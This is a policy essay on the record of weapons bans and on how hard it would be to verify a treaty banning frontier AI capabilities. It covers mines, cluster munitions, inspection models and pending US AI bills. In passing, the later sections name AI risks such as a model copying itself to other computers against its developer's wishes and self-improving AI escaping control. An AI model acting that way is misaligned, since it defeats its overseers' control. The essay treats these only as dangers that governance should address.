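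Autonomous weapons are harder to divide into a part that armies want and a part that they can do without. A drone that selects its own targets is useful because it needs no operator, and supporters of a treaty object to it for the same reason.

The Biological Weapons Convention is the clearest case of a ban that a government signed and then ignored. President Nixon renounced biological weapons for the United States in 1969, when the country had nuclear weapons to deter its enemies and many officials doubted that germs would be of much use in battle. The Soviet Union signed the treaty in 1972 and then expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, but in 1992 Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible. Diplomats later spent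 years drafting an inspection system for the treaty, but the United States rejected it in 2001.

The chemical weapons treaty has by far the strongest checks of the five. Members declare their stocks and relevant factories to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose inspectors visit both. In 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the stocks that members had declared. But Syria joined in 2013 without declaring everything it had, and the organisation's investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin and chlorine on rebel-held towns. Gas had already lost much of its value to the major powers by 1993 because their likely opponents had masks and protective suits.

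### How two treaties left the CCW

The parties to the CCW tried to deal with mines first. At the Review Conference of 1995–96 they tightened the existing rules and treated "smart" mines, which disarm themselves after a time, more leniently than "dumb" ones, but banned neither. The states that used mines most would not go further, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), and any decision needed every state's agreement.

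In October 1996 Canada hosted 50 states and 24 observers at a conference in Ottawa on banning anti-personnel mines. At its close the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return in fourteen months to sign a finished treaty. The rules of the negotiation that followed were very different from the CCW's. As Rosert and Sauer explain, decisions could be taken by a two-thirds majority, and only states that explicitly supported a ban had full voting rights, while all others attended as observers. A government that disliked the ban could not trade its consent for weaker wording, as Russia did at the CCW in November 2026.

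China, India and Russia stayed away from the Mine Ban Treaty negotiations. The United States took part but tried to weaken the text, and it did not join. It argued that it still needed mines on the Korean peninsula, according to Abramson's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (2026), although President Clinton had been an early champion of a ban. On 3 and 4 December 1997, 122 countries signed the treaty. Members promise never to use, produce, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, to destroy their stocks within four years and to clear their mined land within ten. The treaty allows no reservations.

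Norway took the same approach to cluster munitions, which scatter dozens or hundreds of small bomblets. Only 25 states backed a Swedish declaration at the CCW's Review Conference in 2006, and campaigners feared that too few would accept Norway's invitation to Oslo. But the 25 included several European middle powers, and support was growing. In May 2008, 107 states adopted a treaty in Dublin banning the weapons, again without the United States, Russia or China.

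### Whether states outside the treaties changed their conduct

American conduct on mines is the best evidence that a treaty can restrain a power that refuses to sign it. According to Abramson, for more than two decades after 1997 the United States produced no new anti-personnel mines, exported none and used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002. It also gave more money for humanitarian demining than any other country. Rosert and Sauer wrote in 2020 that the treaty had almost completely halted the use, production and trade of these mines, and cited research on its power to make even states that had not joined comply.

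American restraint on anti-personnel mines is weaker evidence of the treaty's influence than it appears. The United States stopped exporting the mines in 1992, five years before the treaty, so it was already restricting them. Its main wars of the period were in Afghanistan and Iraq, where its troops seldom had to hold a line against an advancing army, the situation in which mines are most useful. The restraint did not last once Ukraine was in that situation, and in November and December 2024 the Biden administration announced that it would send anti-personnel mines there. On 2 December 2025 Hegseth rescinded the restrictive policy of 2022 and let commanders decide where to use "non-persistent" mines, which the treaty also bans.

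Other states outside the treaty did less to comply. *Landmine Monitor 2025* (Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, 2025), the campaigners' yearly survey, reports that Russia has used anti-personnel mines extensively in Ukraine since 2022. Myanmar, Iran and North Korea used them too. But the survey lists only twelve states outside the treaty that make mines or keep the option to do so, and only four of these (India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea) appear to be actively producing or developing them.

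The ban on cluster munitions had less influence on states outside it. The United States announced at least seven transfers of the weapons to Ukraine between July 2023 and October 2024 (Human Rights Watch, *Cluster Munitions States Should Uphold Ban Treaty*, 2025). Russia and Ukraine both use them. Iran fired them at Israel repeatedly in 2026, and Thailand used them against Cambodia in 2025 (The National, *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions*, 2026). In September 2025 Israel signed a three-year contract to make cluster munitions and ship them to the United States (Handicap International, *Streubomben Monitor 2026*, 2026). None of these states is a party to the ban. Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, 927 of them in Ukraine (Mines Action Canada, 2026).

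Members kept the bans much better. 94 members of the mine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million mines, which counts against the criticism that a treaty without the major powers is empty. By the end of 2023, members of the cluster munitions treaty had destroyed all their declared stocks, which contained 179 million bomblets, according to a news release on Publicnow (2024). Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) reports no confirmed use by any member since 2008. However, Greece and Ukraine still hold mines that they should have destroyed by 2008 and 2010 respectively.

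### The states that left, and those that stayed

Lithuania became the first state to leave the cluster munitions treaty when its withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025. It said that Russia was using the weapons and that Lithuania needed every available means of deterrence, according to Brussels Signal's *Lithuania officially pulls out of international convention banning cluster bombs* (2025).

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland then left the mine treaty. They gave notice between 27 June and 20 August 2025, and each had to wait six months before its withdrawal took effect. The Baltic states left in December, Finland in January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. They cited Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which they said had fundamentally changed their security. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to produce mines again.

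None of the five states was under attack when it left the mine ban. They left because of a war in a neighbouring country and because the army they feared had never given up mines. All five had accepted the ban for more than a decade, so their exit is strong evidence that states can abandon an established prohibition when they feel threatened.

The five exits from the mine treaty are poor evidence that the prohibition never mattered. If these governments had thought the treaty meaningless, they could have stayed in and quietly bought mines. Instead they gave notice, waited and put up with public criticism, though it was mild enough to bear. At least 47 countries condemned Lithuania's first withdrawal, but the mine treaty's members only expressed "regret" over the five exits at their December 2025 meeting. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this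 was too weak.

Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because the treaty does not let a state withdraw while it is at war. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead. The other members replied that the treaty does not allow suspension, because the ban applies "under any circumstances", including in wartime, as UN Geneva's *UNIDIR Press conference* (2025) explains. *Landmine Monitor 2026* found that Ukraine was using mines, according to ABC News. The ban therefore failed to stop the member that was actually fighting Russia from using mines, although it still legally applies there.

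The withdrawals show that a treaty can lose most of its members along one dangerous border and keep nearly all the rest. Before them, eight of the treaty's 166 members had a land border with Russia. Five of the eight left and Ukraine claims to have suspended the treaty, which leaves only Norway and Russia's ally Belarus. None of the other 158 members left. Tonga joined two days before the first notices of withdrawal, and Lebanon joined after them.

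Norway is the hardest of these cases to explain by threat alone, because it has the same neighbour and allies as Finland. Its border with Russia is about 200 kilometres long, compared with more than 1,300 for Finland's, and lies in the far north. Norway also led the negotiations on cluster munitions and would lose more reputation by leaving a ban of this kind.

The withdrawals from the mine treaty resemble the votes on autonomous weapons. Four of the five EU members that abstained on the General Assembly's 2024 resolution also left the treaty. Romania abstained but stayed in the treaty, while Finland voted for the resolution and left. Still, a country's distance from the Russian army predicts its attitude to both weapons better than EU membership does.

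### Whether autonomous weapons could take the same route

Campaigners were already publicly considering a treaty outside the CCW in 2020, but Rosert and Sauer judged that it was too early. Research on international norms suggests that a new rule starts to spread on its own once about a third of all states, including some influential ones, support it. Only 30 parties to the CCW wanted a ban then. Austria was the only EU member among them, and no government had taken the lead as Canada and Norway had done for earlier bans.

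Support has grown a great deal since then. Campaigners counted 98 supporters in November 2026, about half of the world's states, and France and Germany had backed negotiations the year before. It is less clear that any state would lead talks outside the CCW. The seven governments that proposed a negotiating mandate that October still wanted to work inside it, and South Africa, another supporter of a treaty, had warned against moving the talks.

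The main attraction of leaving the Geneva talks is that supporters could write the rules they lost there, such as the ban on manufacturing unlawful weapons or the Red Cross's proposed ban on systems that target people. Those rules would bind companies as well as armies. If Germany joined a treaty that banned transfers, as the mine treaty does, a German manufacturer could sell Ukraine a drone that follows a target chosen by its pilot, but not one that selects its own targets. Armies outside the treaty would therefore lose some suppliers.

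The same example shows why Germany might refuse to join. Germany would be giving up a weapon that Russia keeps, and denying it to a country that Russia has invaded. Anyone who shares Singapore's doubts about a treaty without the leading military powers can also cite the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

Rosert and Sauer have a more specific objection, which I find more convincing. Campaigners succeeded against mines and lasers by making people recoil from them, which was possible because people could recognise the weapons and their effects. A deminer can hold a mine up to a camera, and its victims lose a foot or a leg. Autonomy, by contrast, is a function that an engineer may be able to add to almost any weapon and an operator may be able to switch on and off. A drone that chose its own target can look exactly like one that a pilot steered, and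 its victims have the same wounds.

This is a serious problem for a treaty that relies on embarrassment to influence outsiders. When investigators find a Russian mine in a Ukrainian field, they know that someone laid a banned weapon. They may not be able to tell from a drone's wreckage whether it was a banned weapon, even now that the expert group has agreed on a definition.

Their other objection is to the campaign's legal argument that machines cannot tell civilians from soldiers. The argument worked against mines, which can't. Rosert and Sauer's earlier article, *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, warned that it also implies that a machine that can tell them apart is acceptable. The American survey experiment on drones supports this warning, since most respondents chose the autonomous drone once they learned that it would make fewer mistakes.

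They recommend that campaigners argue from human dignity, ask for a duty of human control instead of a ban on a category of weapons, and press the CCW to decide by majority vote. The first two ideas have been partly tested. The same drone experiment suggests that concern for dignity may also weaken when lives are at stake. The text of September 2026 did require "control and human judgement", but two months later Russia still refused to negotiate. A vote would have overcome that refusal but left Russia outside the protocol. A treaty made outside the CCW would face the same difficulty.

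### Whether any ban began as a civilian rule

Several of the five treaties followed similar national measures. Nixon gave up biological weapons three years before the treaty. The United States adopted its policy against using blinding lasers before it backed the protocol, and Rosert and Sauer credit that policy with preparing the way. Belgium was the first country to ban anti-personnel mines at home and, in 2006, the first to ban cluster munitions. Advocates of the precedent argument can fairly conclude that a national rule makes an international one easier to obtain.

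But all of these rules were about weapons from the start. Belgium, for example, did not ban a civilian use of explosives and then extend the ban to its army. The closest to an exception is the ban on chemical weapons, which draws on a disgust at poisoning, in murder as well as in war. That disgust is much older than any of the treaties and did not come from laws regulating civilian products.

The chemical weapons treaty is also stricter on the army than on the police, whereas the EU's AI Act restricts the police and exempts the military. The treaty forbids soldiers to use tear gas as a method of warfare but lets police use it on crowds. Governments can therefore accept a stricter rule for war than for civilian life. They had a practical reason in this case, because troops who see a cloud of gas cannot know whether it is tear gas or a lethal agent, and may respond with a lethal one.

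The ban on chemical weapons also brought international inspectors into commercial plants, because many factories can make both pesticides and the ingredients of nerve gas. States did not have to regulate the chemical industry worldwide before banning chemical weapons.

Earlier weapons bans did influence later ones. The mine treaty took the phrase "under any circumstances" from the chemical weapons treaty, according to UN Geneva. Campaigners compared mines to weapons of mass destruction and later called cluster munitions landmines in all but name. In each case they argued that the weapons did similar harm to similar victims. A ban on scoring welfare claimants gives campaigners much less basis for such a comparison with drones.

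### What separates the bans that held

The five states that left the mine treaty allow an unusually good comparison between weapons bans, because each left at least one ban and kept others while worried about the same army. All five still belong to the treaties on chemical and biological weapons and to the protocol on blinding lasers. Lithuania, the only one of the five that had joined the cluster munitions treaty, left that treaty too.

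Inspections do not explain the difference, since all five states stayed in the agreements on germ weapons and blinding lasers, neither of which has inspections. Inspections may still affect whether members cheat, as the Soviet germ weapons programme suggests.

Military value better explains which bans states accept and which they refuse or leave. Mines slow an invading army, and cluster munitions can hit troops and vehicles over a wide area, so a small country next to Russia wants both. Biological weapons and blinding lasers would do little for its defence. Gas would do little more, since Russian troops have masks and Finland and its neighbours rely on their allies' much stronger weapons.

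Russia's membership explains the difference equally well. Russia belongs to the three agreements that the five states kept and to neither of the two treaties that they left or never joined. A government can more easily justify giving up a weapon to its own public if its enemy has promised to do the same. But the United States and other governments accuse Russia of using chemical weapons in Ukraine, and none of the five states left the chemical weapons treaty in response. If they cared mainly about whether Russia followed the same rule, they would at least have considered leaving.

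Autonomous weapons resemble mines in both respects, since armies in Ukraine increasingly want them and Russia refuses to be bound by a ban. If the comparison holds, states far from any front would probably keep a ban that Russia had not joined, while states bordering Russia would be tempted to stay out, or to leave when they felt threatened.

Five cases cannot support a much stronger conclusion. Governments agreed on all five bans, and the two that Rosert and Sauer compare with autonomous weapons are both successes. A fair sample would include failures, such as the campaign against depleted uranium ammunition, which never led to negotiations. Four of the five treaties also date from 1993 to 2008, when the major powers were not preparing to fight each other. The exception is the ban on biological weapons, which the Soviet Union broke on an enormous scale.

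People can also too easily decide, once a weapon is banned, that it had little value. Before the bans, officers doubted the usefulness of biological weapons and had little need for lasers that only blinded people, but they thought landmines indispensable. That view of mines changed in part because campaigners published studies finding that mines had hardly affected the outcome of wars. The governments on Russia's border have now returned to the officers' original view.

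## What the record implies for bans on frontier AI capabilities

Military value explains fairly well which weapons bans governments have kept, but not why they agree on so few. Two rivals that both want a weapon would usually be better off if neither built it, since both would save money and the balance between them would stay the same. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, put the world's military spending in 2016 at $2.7 trillion, about 2.2% of its output. Their theory of why governments seldom agree to arm less also helps identify which obstacles in the Geneva talks a ban on frontier AI capabilities would also face.

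### Inspection needed and inspection tolerable

Coe and Vaynman, two American political scientists, think the familiar explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, is incomplete, because a government that is keeping its word can let in inspectors until its rival is satisfied. But inspectors also see things unrelated to the deal, and checking a base for banned missiles teaches them how to attack it.

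A deal therefore has to meet two requirements. Inspectors must be likely enough to catch cheating that it does not pay. They must also learn so little else that their own government would rather keep the deal than exploit what they found. If inspection means the chance of detecting a violation in a given period, the two requirements become one condition:

inspection needed ≤ inspection tolerable

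When the first number is larger than the second, no amount of inspection can make the deal work.

Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's starkest example. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, yet it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The United States could not tell that the programmes had stopped, which contributed to the 2003 invasion. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might reveal its military weaknesses, while France would not accept broad arms limits without inspections. The most successful agreement of that period covered only the building of large warships, which spies could count.

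According to the theory, governments could always make a deal, however much they wanted the weapon, if inspectors could learn whether a rival was complying without learning anything else. A more valuable weapon would need closer inspection, but some level of inspection would always be enough. The theory therefore implies that military value alone does not rule out a ban on autonomous weapons or frontier AI.

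### A drone and a training run

In the model, a state that cheats for one period, say a month, has a chance λ of completing the weapon. Completing it is worth G more than being caught and punished, and the attempt costs k. Inspectors detect the attempt with probability d, and the rival also finds out if it succeeds. Either way the cheating state loses S, the reward for keeping the deal. Ignoring the discounting of later payoffs, cheating does not pay if

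[λ + d(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

The left side of the inequality is the expected punishment and the right side is the expected profit. The smallest d that satisfies it is the level of inspection needed. The numbers in the table are illustrations, not estimates.

| | Autonomous drone | Large AI training run |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success within a month (λ) | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Gain from success (G) | 32 | 100 |
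| Cost of the attempt (k) | 0.5 | 2 |
| Reward for compliance (S) | 12 | 12 |
| Inspection needed | 50% a month | 63% a month |
| Inspection tolerable | 10% a month | 70% a month |

For the drone, the expected profit is 0.25 × 32 − 0.5, or 7.5. The chance of punishment must therefore be at least 7.5 ÷ 12, or 62.5%. The drone succeeds 25% of the time, which reveals the cheating, so inspectors have to catch half of the attempts that have not yet succeeded.

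Inspectors would find it very hard to detect a banned autonomous drone, because its autonomy is software and its hardware may be no different from a piloted drone's. If one drone in twenty carried the banned program, inspectors who read the code of 14 drones chosen at random would have about an even chance of finding it. But the army could delete the program before an inspection and reload it afterwards, so inspectors would have to arrive unannounced at units near the front. From the code, they would also learn what the drone looks for, how it handles jamming and when it fails, which is enough to defeat the whole fleet. No army would tolerate that in wartime. An army might accept inspectors who look at the outside of the drone and read the manuals, but the table lists the chance of detection by that method as 10%.

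A large training run is easier to inspect because it occupies tens of thousands of chips for months and uses as much electricity as a town. Inspectors could check the power supply, the number of chips, how they are connected and the records of what they computed, without copying the model. The run needs more inspection than the drone because there is more to gain by cheating, but the developer can also tolerate more, and with these numbers a deal is just possible. If inspectors had a 63% chance of detecting a secret run each month, they would miss a three-month run only about 5% of the time.

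The margin is thin, and it depends on what else is on the site. Coe and Vaynman expect inspection to be riskier at military facilities and in countries with more secretive governments. Private companies run the main American data centres, which lowers the risk. But the military now uses their models for intelligence and targeting, and if one data centre serves both the public and classified customers, the tolerable level could fall well below 63%. The Chinese government controls the press and conceals more about its economy, so it would probably find foreign inspectors harder to accept than the American government would.

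A stricter limit on training gives more protection against dangerous models, but it also makes violations harder to detect. An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at its peak, and perhaps 40% of that during training. At that rate, 100,000 chips would perform about 3 × 10^26 operations in 90 days and draw some 140 megawatts, which would be difficult to hide from satellites. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues sets a ceiling of 10^24 operations, which about 1,000 chips could reach in a month. They would draw less than two megawatts and fit in an ordinary building, so the training run would be harder to detect and, in that respect, more like the drone. This is a good reason for the draft's other rule, which forbids even small concentrations of chips outside monitored sites.

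### Telling forbidden work from permitted work

Almost all technology has both civilian and military uses. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) compare 24 military technologies to examine when this prevents arms control. They first consider how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, which determines how much inspection a deal needs. They then consider how widely armies and the civilian economy use the technology, which determines how much inspectors might learn by accident.

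| | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles: few obstacles | Warships and aircraft: inspection reveals a lot, but a deal needs less of it |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology: a deal needs close inspection, but states can usually tolerate it | Drones, cyber weapons and space weapons: a deal needs more inspection than states will accept |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination a "dead zone", where governments failed to agree on limits for almost every technology. They hold other factors equal and do not claim that technology alone decides the outcome. Still, drones fall in this zone, which is discouraging after more than a decade of talks about giving them autonomy.

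By these criteria, frontier AI looks at least as hard to ban as autonomous weapons. A model that helps a company find flaws in its own software can also help an army attack someone else's. Hospitals, banks and intelligence agencies may all use the same model, and switching it from civilian to military work may require only new instructions.

How hard a treaty is to verify depends on the distinctions inspectors have to make. To enforce a ban on military uses of AI, they would need to know what each model is for. A ban on training runs above a certain size would apply whatever the purpose, so they would only have to distinguish a large training run from other heavy computing, such as answering millions of users' questions. This is still a difficult engineering problem, but inspectors would not have to determine anyone's intentions.

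A ban on larger models that applies regardless of purpose takes away their civilian benefits along with the military ones, and governments are reluctant to limit valuable civilian uses. A frontier capability ban may therefore be easier to check than a ban on autonomous weapons but harder for governments to accept.

### The case that Geneva predicts failure

In Geneva, governments refused terms much less demanding than those of a frontier AI ban. The elements of September 2026 mostly restated existing law and involved no foreign inspectors, yet Russia would not negotiate on them. A frontier ban would require inspections at some of the most valuable industrial sites in the world. It would also restrict what governments may build, and in Geneva they dropped that restriction even for unlawful weapons.

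Negotiators would again struggle to agree on definitions. Diplomats took years to agree on what an autonomous weapon is, and "autonomous replication" is no easier to define, since a test can only show what a model did under test conditions. Negotiators could set a threshold in computing operations instead, but they would have to revise it regularly as better algorithms let developers build the same abilities with less computing, and each revision would reopen the dispute.

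Negotiating outside the CCW would not remove the veto, because the United States and China could each defeat a frontier ban under any voting rule by staying out. With majority voting, 150 countries without a frontier developer could adopt a ban on frontier training, but it would not stop any training runs. The mine treaty could at least have some effect, because its members had mines to destroy.

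Some sceptics go further. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP 2026), an American think tank, ridicules the idea that hostile states will limit "the capabilities they deem critical to their political goals". It adds that the United States hesitates to denounce violations and often keeps to an agreement long after its opponents have stopped. The Soviet biological weapons programme fits this description, but the general claim is too strong, because the Cold War superpowers limited nuclear missiles that both considered critical. According to Coe and Vaynman, they mostly chose limits that each could check from outside, and accepted inspectors in the rare cases where the risk seemed low.

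The Geneva talks also expose a gap in Coe and Vaynman's theory. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that verification matters only once rivals are open to a deal in principle. The weapons talks broke down before that point because Russia refused to negotiate, so nobody had to discuss inspections. Governments may have foreseen that nobody could verify a ban and decided not to waste their time, but in public they argued about existing law and timing. If governments are also unwilling to consider a deal on frontier AI, even excellent inspection technology would not produce a treaty.

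### The case that it does not

The last objections in Geneva came from Russia, which has no leading frontier developer. The United States and China could agree on frontier AI without Russia, at least at first, whereas a ban on autonomous weapons without Russia could not have been expected to change much in Ukraine. Their conduct in the weapons talks was not encouraging, since the United States opposed a timetable for binding rules and China was noncommittal. However, neither was being asked to give up a technology that might act against its owner, as frontier AI might.

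Negotiators of a frontier AI ban would also have fewer parties to satisfy and fewer sites to watch, because only a few companies can train the most capable models, whereas hundreds of workshops can build a drone. Countries without such companies have some influence too, because the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea supply the machines, chips and memory that the developers need.

The shared danger matters most, and the inequality shows how much. Suppose a government gains 100 from a secret training run if it keeps control of the result and loses 200 if it does not. At a 10% chance of losing control, the expected gain falls from 100 to 70, and the monthly chance of detection needed to deter cheating falls from 63% to 35%. At a 20% chance of losing control, the detection chance needed is only 7%. From about 23% upwards, the government would do better to comply even without inspections.

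A ban's prospects then depend almost entirely on what governments believe about the danger. A government that puts the danger at 2% would need nearly as much inspection (57%) as one that sees no danger. Governments that trust their engineers most would be the most tempted to cheat, and they may also have the best engineers. Public warnings from scientists could therefore do more for a treaty than a precedent in civilian law, if officials in both Washington and Beijing find them convincing.

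The abilities that campaigners want to ban also differ in how evenly their danger is shared. Nobody benefits from a model that copies itself to other computers against its developer's wishes, but a model that breaks into foreign networks on command helps the country that owns it. A ban on the second kind would therefore face the same resistance as a ban on autonomous drones. AI that improves itself falls in between. It might escape control, but a government that expected to control it would see an enormous advantage in having it first.

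Political will can change too. According to New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), uncertainty after a change of leaders or during social unrest can make arms control between adversaries possible. A government's position in November 2026 may therefore be a poor guide to its position in 2030. But a new administration can make agreement less likely, as happened in 2025 when the United States turned against the UN resolutions on autonomous weapons.

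The weapons talks are thus a fairly good guide to bans on capabilities that strengthen whoever has them, but a poor guide to bans on AI that governments expect nobody will be able to control. Campaigners who put both kinds of ban on one list of red lines risk losing the second because of opposition to the first.

### AI and the decision to launch nuclear weapons

Rivals have already accepted one limit on AI in an area central to their security. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, Keating (2026) traces the idea to people like Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 rightly judged that a computer's warning of American missiles was false.

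The statement is not a treaty, and it doesn't let either side inspect the other's command system. Inspection is hardly necessary, because a leader gains little by letting software start a nuclear war without human approval and could lose everything. G in the inequality is therefore close to zero or negative. This supports the hopeful case for limits on AI that nobody could control, but not the precedent argument, because fear of an accidental launch predates any civilian AI ban by decades.

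The two presidents' agreement on this was also bilateral, and a multilateral text met more resistance. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, which called for human control over them. The United States and Russia voted against it, although the United States had publicly committed to much the same principle in 2022, along with Britain and France. In Geneva in 2026, the United States similarly opposed terms from the Pentagon's own ethical principles.

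The limit is also very narrow. Keating describes a CNN report from September 2026 that the American military had prepared to board a Chinese ship during the war with Iran. An analyst using AI had wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Aircraft were in the air when someone found the mistake, and one of CNN's sources thought the incident had almost started a war. People made every decision, so a rule about who may launch a missile would not have prevented the incident.

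The president of the ICRC asked for much more in her statement to the UN Security Council on 24 November 2026. Its title says that no weapon, technology or method of war should put hostilities beyond the limits of human control (ICRC, 2026). A rule that broad would restrict tools that armies use every day. Frontier AI could produce the same split. Governments might readily agree that no AI may copy itself without permission, but refuse to limit the automated research that could lead to an AI that can.

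### Whom the frontier AI measures bind

An international ban would need domestic laws to enforce it, and existing measures and proposals suggest whom those laws would cover.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who has duties | Defence and intelligence agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | In force | Companies that put a model on the EU market | Not covered when they build a model for their own use |
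| White House accord | Voluntary | Six companies | No duties |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Frontier developers, according to size | Probably not covered |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Developers that want to release a model | Probably not covered |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Frontier developers | Probably not covered, but it could limit what they can buy |

The EU AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce serious risks from their most capable models. The Act's military exclusion, in Article 2(3), covers AI systems, but these duties apply to a model when a company puts it on the market. A company that sells one model to both the public and an army must therefore still meet them, although a defence ministry that trained a model for itself and never sold it would not have to. The rules do not prohibit any capability outright, so they are a weak template for a ban.

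The White House accord of September 2026 commits its signatories to even less. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering making the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. But they concern how companies run themselves, so even a binding version would not obviously restrain the Pentagon.

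President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, an earlier American measure, set up voluntary government reviews of frontier models and treated the security agencies mainly as customers. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), written for several advocacy groups, objected that the review process was confidential and gave the government priority access to the models. The order promises that the best and most secure technology will be "deployed rapidly" (quoted in Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI*, 2026) and directs the Defense Department to prioritise cyber defence. Early access to the most capable models gives a government another reason to want companies to keep building them.

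*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three more ambitious proposals before Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. Their duties fall on developers. For example, the July version of the FRONTIER Act sets requirements according to the developer's size (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The text in *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) counts development spending "in interstate or foreign commerce", which describes a company better than an intelligence agency.

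The bill's committee referrals also suggest that it does not cover the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House sent it to the committees on energy and commerce and on science. A bill that regulated the military or the intelligence agencies would normally also go to the committees that oversee them. American courts would probably not read the bill to cover them either. In Return Mail v. Postal Service (2019), the Supreme Court applied an old presumption that a statute regulating a "person" does not regulate the federal government. Representative Trahan has since revised the bill, so its scope could still change, but Congress would have to include the agencies explicitly.

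Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. A Pentagon laboratory could avoid this requirement without an exemption, because it would have no reason to release its model. A company that built a model for one classified customer might also avoid it, depending on how the final text defines a release.

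The SAFE AI Act comes closest of the three to a frontier capability ban. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) presents it as a set of duties for frontier laboratories. Hashim and colleagues report that government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. The regulator could also limit how fast a model's capabilities grow or the resources used to develop it, and could in effect forbid fully automated AI research. Most of these provisions would not take effect for 18 months.

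Such a limit could affect the military indirectly because, unlike a ban on a use, it restricts what every customer can buy, including customers the law exempts. If the regulator stopped a developer from training a more capable model, the Pentagon could not buy that model, even if the law never mentioned the Pentagon. An exemption for work under defence contracts would undo this effect, so that is the clause to watch for in the final text. The Pentagon's response when Anthropic refused to drop two contract terms suggests that it would ask for such an exemption.

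These proposals could also help a later treaty in a more practical way than the precedent argument usually assumes. They could give evaluators and AI companies experience with inspection, which a ban on social scoring does not. Evaluators who had spent years inside the companies would know what they need to see to verify a limit, and the companies would know how to show it without giving away their models. This knowledge would narrow the gap between the inspection a treaty needs and what governments can tolerate.

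An exemption for national security would do more damage in a treaty than in a domestic law. A country that regulates its companies but exempts its military laboratories still gets safer companies. Under a treaty, the same exemption would allow the training runs that a rival fears most, at the sites where inspectors are least welcome. Inspectors would also have to find out whether a large run was civilian or military, which they would not need to do if all large runs were banned.
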